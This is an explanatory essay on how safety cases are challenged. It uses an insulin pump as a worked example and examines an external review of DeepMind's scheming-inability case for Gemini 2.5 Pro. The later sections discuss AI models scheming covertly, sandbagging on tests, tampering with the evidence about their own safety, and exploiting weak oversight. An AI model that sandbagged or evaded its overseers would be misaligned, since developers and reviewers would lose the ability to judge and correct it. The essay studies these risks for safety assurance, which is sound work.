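# Adversarial challenge of safety cases: how arguments that a system is safe are attacked, defended and judged

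## Safety cases and why someone is asked to attack them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and medical devices, and since 2024 researchers and some AI developers have taken up the idea. A case that covers more than safety is usually called an assurance case.

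Safety cases began in Britain and spread after accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The most recent addition is high-rise housing, after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

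Each adoption moved a burden from the regulator to the operator. Under older regulation, the regulator wrote detailed rules and the operator showed that it had followed them. A typical rule, cited in Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), told builders to drill rivet holes rather than punch them. Such rules come from past accidents, so they help little with a machine unlike its predecessors. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and must then explain, in a safety case, why the chosen means are enough.

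### The pump and the 400 tests

*Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) uses a portable insulin pump as a small example. The pump reads the wearer's blood sugar from a sensor, computes how much insulin is needed, and delivers it. Hazard analysis identifies eight ways it could do harm: overdose, underdose, a flat battery, electrical interference with other medical equipment, parts breaking off in the body, infection, poor sensor contact and allergic reaction. To prevent overdose, the designers set a limit on any single dose, called maxDose. Testers run 400 tests without seeing the pump exceed this limit, and the engineers conclude that it will not.

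The example isn't far-fetched. The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps for just this kind of document, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Laid out by its parts, the argument looks like this:

| Part | What it is | In the pump's safety case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top claim | The statement the decision rests on | The pump is acceptably safe to operate |
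| Lower claims | Statements that together support the top claim | The design deals with each of the eight hazards; in particular, no single dose will exceed maxDose |
| Evidence | Observations and measurements | 400 tests, no dose above maxDose |
| Inference | The step from evidence or lower claims to a higher claim | No excess in 400 tests, therefore no excess in use |

All the difficulty is in the last row. Even if the tests resemble real use and failures occur at random, a pump that overdoses its wearer once in every thousand doses would still pass all 400 tests about two times in three (0.999 to the power 400 is 0.67). Testers would need around 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. For any argument of this form, Yuan and Kelly ask how rigorous the testing was and whether the testers carried it out properly.

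A third doubt would remain even if testing were perfect, because the tests compare the pump with its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Yuan and Kelly give the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993. Braking in the air is dangerous, so the designers had locked the brakes until both wheels touched down. In the crosswind the aircraft came down on one wheel, the brakes did not work for about nine seconds, and the plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. More tests against the same specification would not have helped. For the pump, the second kind of evidence that Yuan and Kelly suggest is a mathematical proof that the software never exceeds maxDose. The proof guards against a coding error that 400 tests happened to miss, but if maxDose is too high for a small child, neither the tests nor the proof will reveal it.

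### Who writes the case and who checks it

In British defence procurement, the contractor who builds a system also writes its safety case. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, sets the rules. The contractor writes on behalf of a Duty Holder, a ministry official responsible for the system's safety, and also sets up the safety committee that reviews and endorses the work. The ministry may appoint an Independent Safety Auditor but need not, and the auditor may be employed by the contractor. The contractor and the Duty Holder accept the remaining risk when they agree that the evidence is sufficient. The crew who will operate the system rely on the argument most, but they may never read it. Later guidance for the ministry's own project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for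 review by independent experts only "where necessary".

Most people who read a draft safety case would like it to succeed. One reason this matters is confirmation bias, which Rushby defines as the human tendency to seek information that confirms a hypothesis rather than information that refutes it. The bias does not require dishonesty. White (2014), who had written a number of safety cases, accepted in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that one starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, and wondered whether anybody would begin without that expectation. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, saying in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

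Contractors also have a financial reason not to find a fatal flaw late in a project, since they would have to pay for a redesign and explain the delay. Ministry officials clearly know this, because their current advice is that no commercial or financial interest should compromise an auditor's judgement.

A safety case is also meant to persuade, since the ministry's definition asks for it to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". This is reasonable, because an argument that convinces nobody can't support a decision. But persuasive writing directs the reader's attention to what is on the page. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the ministry's guidance on argument diagrams, warns that readers find it harder to notice an omission than to review what the author has presented, and that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. A reviewer of the insulin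 pump can check the eight hazards in the diagram, but nothing in it points to a ninth.

### Leveson's objection and the advocates' reply

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. Her main complaint is that people who have to make this argument will look for evidence that supports it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias first among the problems she raises and accepts that a good case must also address why the system may be unsafe. Researchers who work on safety cases mostly agree. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some of the standard criticisms as resting on false premises, such as that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development, but they consider the risk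 of confirmation bias a credible criticism.

Leveson prefers to require a set process. In a 2014 thread titled *NYTimes* on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson argued that engineers who must follow one have no opportunity for the bias, because they do not choose which information to show the regulator and cannot leave out the negative evidence. An engineer who must report the result of every prescribed test does have less room to be selective than one who assembles a portfolio of evidence. But somebody still has to choose the process, and Yuan and Kelly note that a team can follow every prescribed step and leave a software hazard uncontrolled. Leveson's remedy protects against selective reporting but does less about hazards that nobody thought to prescribe a test for.

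Advocates of safety cases would instead keep the argument and require somebody to attack it. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, concedes that Leveson's points about confirmation bias are important, but answers that this bias is exactly why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He thinks her paper gives too little attention to the regulator and relies too heavily on one notorious failure, the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. He also disputes her statement that industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, and finds no source for it. Wilkinson is hardly neutral, since he regulated North Sea platforms for ten years at the UK's Health and Safety Executive and then helped to design the Australian offshore regulator.

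His reply works only if the regulator actually challenges the safety case. In the same 2014 thread, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as fearing that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when the regulator should be adversarial. If she is right, the person appointed to challenge a safety case can become biased by reviewing it. Peter Ladkin (2014) was unconvinced, and asked why the same bias does not strongly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf. The question is fair, but Leveson could answer that those engineers check compliance with set procedures, which is what she recommends.

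Data do not settle whether safety cases work. Wilkinson admits that major disasters are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of a safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sound, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work. Both camps agree that a safety argument deserves limited trust if only its supporters have examined it.

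Rushby shares it, and proposes vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view, who raise plausible reasons for doubt at each step and check whether the argument withstands them. A reason for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference is called a defeater. His largest worry is that perhaps only the developer and the certifying authority ever read a safety case written for one system, whereas hundreds of specialists may scrutinize an industry guideline. He therefore wants most cases to start from templates that a whole community has already examined critically.

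### The duty to refute

British defence officials put the demand for attack in writing. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56, released in January 2005, stopped mandating specific processes and asked suppliers to justify their systems through explicit arguments. Because suppliers could now choose their own arguments, someone had to test them. Yuan and Kelly quote clause 9.5.6 of the standard, under which the evidence and arguments in a safety case "should be challenged in an attempt to refute them" throughout the life of the system. The clause also covers the search for counter-evidence, which is evidence that could undermine a previously accepted argument, and asks for the search to be recorded in the safety case.

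This is a strong demand, because a reviewer can conscientiously check safety cases for completeness for years without ever trying to refute one. But it was probably guidance. The clause says "should", and it does not appear in the mandatory part of the 2007 issue of the standard, which reserves "shall" and "must" for obligations. The nearest obligation there is more passive. If data from the system in use may refute the safety case, the contractor must find out the true situation and correct whatever is wrong, but this obligation does not require the contractor to look for such data.

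The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) goes further. It changes every "should" among the requirements to "shall", and the contractor now has to carry out engineering work "capable of detecting counter-evidence". For the pump, that would rule out a test programme that covered only easy, mid-range doses. But the contractor must design the search for counter-evidence, even though it has the most to lose from finding any.

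In 2008, Tim Kelly asked in the newsletter of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club whether safety cases were working. He wrote that a proper review needs someone to develop and defend the argument and someone else to challenge its assumptions, and one of his complaints was that the second person is too often missing. He and Yuan repeat this complaint in their 2011 paper. It is a practitioner's impression and not a count, but Kelly developed the most widely used notation for drawing safety arguments, so he had good reason to want safety cases to work.

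### AI developers take up the form

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety cases reached the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. Two groups of researchers, led by Clymer and by Buhl, proposed the method and pointed to its record in nuclear power and aviation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases the same year and later published sketches of possible cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Developers' risk reports serve much the same purpose, since they argue from test results that the remaining danger is acceptable.

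One of the institute's sketches is an inability argument for cyberattacks, which aims to show that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Testers set the model dangerous tasks, and when it fails, the developer concludes that it will also fail at them in the real world. The argument has the same structure as the one for the insulin pump, but a model is far harder to specify than a pump.

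Feakins and colleagues think that the people who brought safety cases to AI adopted the name and the rationale but not the engineering practice. In established practice, work on the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is scrapped. The AI versions mostly justify a release after developers have finished building the model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash would never be enough. They also find a published diagram in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. In the terms of the table above, the diagram lacks an inference, which is the part a critic would most want to examine. They add that if none of the older techniques carry over to AI,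 the track record that made safety cases attractive doesn't carry over either.

The critics come from the University of York, where much of the older method was developed, and they are defending their own discipline, though they acknowledge that the AI researchers' testing is rigorous. The two communities also disagree about what form an organised attack on a safety case should take. One influential AI paper recommends that reviewers read a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

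Most safety cases get some review, mostly from cooperative reviewers who help the proposer, the team that puts the case forward, improve it. For the insulin pump, a good cooperative reviewer would strengthen the case by asking for more tests near the dose limit and suggesting that the proposer add the mathematical proof. A challenger, whose job is to defeat the case, might spend the same amount of time trying to make the pump overdose someone, or asking who chose maxDose and for what body weight. If both are equally skilled and honest, what does the challenger find that the cooperative reviewer would have missed, and how often?

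## Attacking the argument and attacking the system

A challenger can attack an insulin pump itself or the argument that it is safe. People call both red-teaming, after the military practice of having one team play the enemy. A tester who attacks the pump looks for a combination of button presses, sensor readings and battery failures that makes it overdose its wearer. A critic of the argument can work without touching a pump, looking for a false premise, a missing hazard, an undefined term or a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence.

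Either attack can succeed where the other fails. Suppose maxDose is right for every patient and the software has no errors. No tester will cause an overdose, but the safety case is still bad, because 400 clean tests can't show that the pump will never exceed its limit. A critic could quickly find that flaw by reading the argument. Now suppose the software doubles any dose in progress at midnight. The critic can point out that 400 tests could miss a fault like this, but to find it somebody has to run the pump at midnight or read the code.

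A system can also pass every test because the testers chose the wrong ones. *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Safety analysts often study only the accidents they expect to be worst and assume that the plant will cope with milder ones. For the reactor at Three Mile Island, they assumed that a small break in the cooling pipes would be less severe than a large one, but it turned out to be worse. More simulations of large breaks would have made the analysts more confident without exposing the mistake, because finding it required someone to ask why small breaks needed no analysis of their own.

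### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2026 a team of outsiders published a long attack on one AI developer's argument. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined a case that Google DeepMind had made public in May 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini has no such goals. It argued that Gemini could not do severe harm even if it had them. As the reviewers reconstruct it, the argument has two premises:

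1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is, how its developer has deployed it and who is watching, together with the ability to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these two abilities.

The logic is valid. If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, it cannot cause severe harm. An attacker therefore has to undermine a premise or show that a term changes meaning within the argument.

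DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini did badly on most of them, which is the reassuring result in tests of this kind. For the first premise, DeepMind cited published work on situational awareness and defended the stealth requirement by analogy with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

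### How the review worked

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Some of them had never worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its top claim before they started, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the team worked only from published documents.

The team began by training in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others. Next the team examined the scope of the case (what system it covered and what decision it was meant to support) and checked the logic step by step. Two members each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work.

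The team also drew its own model of the deployed system and brainstormed ways the system could do severe harm. Some members assessed the test results while others looked for counter-examples and read the literature DeepMind had cited. Finally, the team built three arguments of its own against the case.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an attitude they took from Leveson. They also wanted to show that Assurance 2.0 works for outside reviewers. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented the method, so their praise for it is somewhat weaker evidence.

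### What the reviewers found

Several of the problems were in the wording of the case. DeepMind did not define severe harm in its paper, and in other work it left the threshold for society to decide, so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also limited its case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The top claim in its diagram was that Gemini could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the argument in the text covered only harm through scheming.

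DeepMind had no published model of the system either, so it was unclear whether "the AI model" meant the bare network or the network together with its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors. The reviewers drew a version with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind's tests examined only one, the language model at the core. The other ten can make up for what the language model lacks. A prompt may give the model information about its surroundings that it could not have worked out itself, and a program that chains many small actions may produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious.

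For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. This is the ratio P(E|C)/P(E|not C), where E is the evidence and C is the claim. A ratio near 1 means the evidence is nearly worthless. The reviewers declined to publish numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

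They rated the evidence verbally, as moderate support for the claim that Gemini does badly at these tasks and weak support for the claim that it lacks the corresponding abilities in deployment. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one puzzle, in which the model must notice that it cannot finish a task without editing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it uses tools poorly, or it might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind had done nothing to rule out sandbagging.

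The published list contains 20 defeaters, and the reviewers mark ten as already noted by DeepMind. Those ten concern the quality of the tests and the differences between an AI and an employee, such as how fast an AI works. The defeaters that only the outside reviewers raised include the overbroad top claim and the information that a prompt can supply. Insiders could easily overlook these because they know what they meant and think of the model as the product. DeepMind listed the shared ten as limitations and kept its conclusion, while the reviewers insisted that a developer must either resolve a doubt or estimate the risk it leaves and explain why that risk is acceptable.

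How much these criticisms matter depends on what the case was for. DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had relied on the case to approve a deployment, but they judged it as if someone had. If it was a research paper, its lack of a hazard log and numerical risk targets is largely irrelevant, though the objections to the two premises still stand.

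### Do accidents refute a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers attacked DeepMind's analogy with employees. DeepMind's diagram based this analogy on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and listed threat modelling and examples as the evidence. Instead of examples, the reviewers found one short paragraph of assertion, and they offered two counterexamples.

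In two costly software failures, nobody at the company responsible was hiding anything. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate the reviewers cite, cost the UK alone at least $2 billion. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

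The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to DeepMind's claim if the claim is read literally. Knight Capital is a poor counterexample even on that reading, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

But DeepMind was writing about scheming, and the charitable reading of its claim is that people who try to do severe harm get caught unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so it is only indirect evidence about this claim. Still, someone checking a software update can't see the motive behind it, so a file that got through by mistake could also have got through on purpose. This suggests that a saboteur with the right access might need very little stealth.

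It does not show how easily a saboteur could find such a file. Software companies release enormous numbers of changes, and very few cause a disaster. Anyone who wanted to repeat the outage would have to know in advance which fault the checks would miss. Others might also discover a scheming model's plan, particularly if its developer reads its written reasoning, whereas an engineer's honest mistake involves no plan.

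The reviewers mentioned a better example only in an appendix. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on bets that one of its traders had concealed. He acted deliberately and under ordinary supervision, and the loss is well above the threshold. DeepMind could still answer that a trader who hides positions of that size for months has top human-level stealth, in which case the example supports its premise. Nobody can settle this until DeepMind defines top human-level stealth.

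The counter-examples therefore refute the claim as DeepMind wrote it and leave the narrower claim about saboteurs unproven. In a safety case, an unproven claim is nearly as bad as a refuted one, because the proposer has to supply the proof. The reviewers also described routes to harm that involve no sabotage. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a supposedly closed environment but gives it a privileged account and an open internet connection. A model in that position might do severe harm without hiding anything if it were good at hacking and long-range planning.

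### First impressions and structured reading

By the team's own account, its members' pooled first impressions, after a few days' reading, included many of the problems that they later worked out in detail. All of them could see that the case was incomplete, and those with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering spotted more problems. They were not untrained readers, however, as the team had finished its training in safety case methods only the week before.

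The structured stage seems to have been worthwhile where someone had to count or look things up. It took patient work to establish that nine tests were really one, and to check a paper by Ngo and colleagues that DeepMind cited to show that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers found that the paper also discusses alignment failures that don't require it. The benefit is hard to judge more exactly because the reviewers published only the early doubts they had failed to follow up.

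The team wrote down four objections to DeepMind's argument at the start, then spent six weeks on structured analysis without developing them. The first was that DeepMind had asked whether the model can scheme, not whether it tends to. The second was that DeepMind had treated scheming ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part. The third was that a model doesn't need stealth where nobody is monitoring effectively. The fourth was that an argument that relies on human oversight may not be an inability argument at all.

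The last of the four became important in August 2026, when two of the reviewers returned to DeepMind's case with new colleagues. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company called RobotCorp that wants Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. They tried to reuse DeepMind's case as one component of RobotCorp's and had to withdraw the premise that overseeing an AI works as well as overseeing a person. DeepMind could assume its own oversight arrangements, but a customer who buys the model does not get them. They concluded that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case, one that depends on the safeguards around a model. They also had to lower the threshold for harm about a hundredfold, from $1 billion to $10 million or a single death.

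The team's first reading had therefore raised a doubt that its structured analysis left undeveloped, and only an attempt to *use* the argument showed how much that doubt mattered. Some of the same people did both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Neither study shows whether challengers find more than cooperative reviewers do, because no cooperative team of equal skill spent the same four person-months reading the same case.

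DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. It still tracks the two abilities, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. The reviewers had raised this complaint about the 2025 case, but many other researchers worry about sandbagging too, and there is no sign that the review prompted the section.

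Barrett and colleagues expect that developers of the most capable systems will soon be unable to argue from inability. They point to an incident in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent displayed both stealth and situational awareness.

### Counter-cases and risk cases

Most of the 20 defeaters attach to a particular box in DeepMind's diagram. A critic who works this way accepts the developer's outline and has nowhere to write an objection to something the developer left out. A challenger can instead write a counter-case, a separate structured argument that the system is unsafe or that the top claim lacks adequate support.

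The reviewers built three counterarguments. The first is against DeepMind's use of test results, and the second is against its reliance on human oversight. In the third, they argue that tests of a product can never justify deployment by themselves, because tests reveal nothing about the organisation. The reviewers ask, for example, whether the company retests after each update, whether the model could have tampered with the software that tests it, and whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a release. DeepMind's diagram had no box for any of this, so the reviewers could hardly have raised it just by annotating the diagram.

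Counter-cases demand more of the defender than of the challenger. The first counter-case contains six lines of attack, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough, while DeepMind would have to answer all six. That seems fair where the stakes are high, but it encourages challengers to include objections that would defeat every safety case of the same type. One of the six holds that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no amount of testing from the outside can demonstrate. By the arithmetic used for the pump, a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to deploy a frontier model on the strength of tests, but it does not help decide whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is more dangerous than another model or whether better tests would have improved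 the case.

The three counter-cases are meant to show only that DeepMind has not proved that Gemini won't cause severe harm. A risk case of the kind proposed for AI is more ambitious, since its author has to argue that the system is actually dangerous.

The term "risk case" has an older meaning. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review and found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes his reason, which was to focus attention on the fact that they are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". His risk case would have replaced the safety case and done the same job, so it might have changed the author's attitude but would not have given the author an opponent.

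The AI version is adversarial when read alongside the developer's safety case, because it departs from the original idea in the way that Feakins and colleagues object to. A second document could include evidence that the developer did not want to discuss.

A better objection is that a risk case puts a heavier burden of proof on the challenger than a counter-case does. A counter-case against the insulin pump need only show that 400 tests are too few, whereas a risk case must identify a plausible way for the pump to hurt someone, and the challenger probably has less money and less access than the manufacturer. If the regulator then approves whichever document is more convincing, a weak risk case helps the manufacturer. Pairing the two documents is therefore safe only if the regulator will also reject a weak safety case when the risk case against it is weak.

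### An assessor's own case

A reviewer can write a separate argument without being hostile. Gao and colleagues, working with an expert who knew the US nuclear regulations, built an assurance case from the assessor's side to help judge what the applicant submits. Their example is the emergency shutdown system of the APR1400 nuclear reactor.

They started by asking, as an experienced assessor would, whether faults in the equipment that feeds signals to the shutdown system could make it miss a shutdown. They turned this into a claim that no credible fault of that kind would do so, then asked what would have to be true to support the claim. One branch of the argument covers design and another covers operation and maintenance. Under design, they separated random failures of single parts from systematic failures, such as a fire or a software bug, that can disable several parts at once.

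Gao and colleagues then added a third branch for all other failures. The US regulations describe their list of design criteria as unfinished, so an applicant who covers everything on it may still have missed something. Such a branch gives the assessor of the insulin pump a reason to ask about a ninth hazard, but it cannot identify one. Gao and colleagues fill theirs with general precautions such as conservative design and several layers of defence.

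For single random failures, the assessor checks whether the applicant has identified the failure, characterised it and dealt with it. Gao and colleagues use the Fukushima disaster to show how characterisation can go wrong. The plant's designers knew about tsunamis and had a seawall, but they underestimated the worst case, and the waves reached 13 to 14 metres. A reviewer using a checklist of hazards would probably have missed this error, because tsunamis were a known hazard and the plant had a defence against them.

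The assessor's argument is not a counter-case, because its top claim is still that the shutdown system works. The advantage of this approach is that the assessor decides what needs support before the applicant's outline can influence that decision. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend the same order. They advise listing the ways the system could do harm, and judging how much rigour it needs, before reading what the developer wrote on either subject. Gao and colleagues offer a worked example, not an experiment, so it is unknown how many more flaws an assessor would find this way.

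### What a critic cannot learn from the document

The reviewers could not check whether DeepMind's test results were accurate, so they took the scores as given and asked what would follow from them. DeepMind had released its tests, so an outsider could have rerun them, but that would have meant attacking the system as well as the argument.

They also could not find out what DeepMind had left out. They saw no hazard log, numerical risk targets or assessment of the remaining risk, but acknowledged that such documents might exist inside the company. A critic who has only the published case cannot tell whether DeepMind never did this work or did it and kept it private. The first would be a reason to worry about Gemini, while the second would mean that the published case is incomplete but the model may be no less safe.

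More access would help reviewers. The evaluation group METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports. The reviewers of DeepMind's case ask developers to supply logs from test runs, monitor outputs and examples of near misses, and, where possible, to let trusted outsiders run the tests themselves.

AI poses a further difficulty that the pump does not. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI agent working inside a company could in principle interfere with the evidence about its own safety, or present reviewers with more complexity than they can follow. They recommend that wherever an AI system can take part in its own assessment, the developer's safety case should address how far anyone can trust the records it might have influenced.

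## How doubts are stated, attached to the argument and closed

A useful defeater (a doubt raised against a safety argument) names the part of the argument it threatens and states what would have to be true for that part to fail. If a critic says only that an insulin pump might be unsafe, its manufacturer has no specific claim to answer.

In 2013, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, sorted defeaters into three kinds according to what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to a claim. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater attacks an inference, by describing circumstances in which the evidence is good but the conclusion is still in doubt. The pump's argument is open to all three:

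| Kind | What it attacks | Defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | The claim that no single dose will exceed maxDose | Unless the software doubles a dose in progress at midnight |
| Undermining | The evidence of 400 tests with no dose above maxDose | But the testers used last year's version of the software |
| Undercutting | The inference from no excess in 400 tests to no excess in use | Unless 400 tests are too few to reveal a rare fault |

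If the midnight fault exists, the claim is false and somebody could be hurt. If the testers used old software or ran too few tests, the claim may still be true, but the manufacturer has not shown that it is.

Working the earlier arithmetic backwards shows how serious the undercutting defeater is. If the pump exceeds maxDose at random, with probability p on each dose, it passes all 400 tests with probability (1 − p)^400, which is 5% when p is about 0.0075. So 400 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 0.75%, or one dose in 134. A wearer who takes five doses a day takes 134 doses in less than four weeks.

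Even that weak bound holds only if the tests represent real use. If the testers tried only mid-range doses on a laboratory bench, the bound applies only to those conditions. Ten thousand more such tests without a failure would lower it from 0.75% to about 0.03%, but the manufacturer would still know nothing about the failure rate for large doses given to people who are moving around.

### Eliminative argumentation

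People usually build a safety case by collecting evidence in its favour. Goodenough and colleagues instead proposed listing the reasons why a claim might be false and trying to eliminate them one by one, an approach that became known as eliminative argumentation. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 suggested establishing scientific theories in this way. Under this approach, a successful test counts only once somebody has identified the doubt that it removes.

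Their worked example is the keypad of a medical device, and the claim is that its markings are unambiguous. Experts might find an ambiguity when they review the design, or users might make errors because they misread the keys. The developer has a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. Many safety cases would stop there, but Goodenough and colleagues go on to doubt both eliminations:

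- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The users may have been untypical.
- The conditions of use may have been untypical.

These six doubts replace the original two, because eliminating all six also eliminates both of those. In the example, the developer eliminates four and leaves the last two open. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six". They insist that it is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. A score of 6|6 would mean only that the developer had eliminated every doubt on the list.

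A critic can also doubt the grounds for each elimination. The developer trusts the review because the experts followed accepted practice, but a critic could ask who checked that they did. Goodenough and colleagues accept that this could go on forever, and they end a branch when they judge that no further doubt is credible. The notation has a mark, "Is OK", for an inference that nobody can undercut. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that this mark applies only where the premise and the conclusion are equivalent, so stopping anywhere else is a matter of judgement.

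The software company BlackBerry QNX adopted the method for its own safety cases. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* argues that the method puts confirmation bias to good use by asking the engineer to argue that the system is *unsafe*. That seems plausible, though the engineer who lists the doubts still knows which answer the company wants.

### Why the count means little

The score is the weakest part of the method, because it gives every doubt equal weight. If the pump's engineers have dealt with seven of its eight hazards, the score is 7|8 whether the remaining hazard is an overdose or an allergic rash.

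The score also depends on how finely the author divides the doubts. In the keypad example, the developer could split the eliminated doubt about inaccurate logs into ten specific ways for a log to be wrong, eliminate all ten, and report 13|15 instead of 4|6, although the keypad would be no safer. Goodenough and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they call the denominator "not so interesting" and look mainly at the number of doubts still open, which is two in both versions. But that number also depends on the division, because splitting "untypical conditions" into darkness, gloves and a moving ambulance would turn two open doubts into four.

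A team that lists one doubt and eliminates it scores 1|1, which formally means total confidence. A team that lists 100 and eliminates 99 gets a lower score, though it has probably done far better work. The list itself is valuable because readers can use the wording of the open doubts to decide whether they matter, which they can't do from the score.

Giving each doubt a probability would solve the weighting problem, but it requires very high confidence in each component of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a seven-component fragment of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993 to the power 7 is 0.95). They thought such figures would be very hard to justify, particularly for predictions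 about the future. They assumed that the claim needs all seven components and that these are independent, so a claim with several separate lines of support might need less confidence in each component.

### Putting doubts on the diagram

Kelly's notation for drawing safety arguments, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), shows claims as boxes and evidence as circles. Version 3 of its standard, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club published in 2021, has a dialectic extension for recording challenges. A critic challenges a box, or the connection between two boxes, by linking a new claim or piece of evidence to it. The proposer can challenge the challenge in the same way. If a challenge succeeds, the author marks its target as defeated.

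In GSN, challenges are added to an argument that is complete without them, whereas in eliminative argumentation the argument depends on them. Without its defeaters, the keypad diagram would not show why the developer had collected logs.

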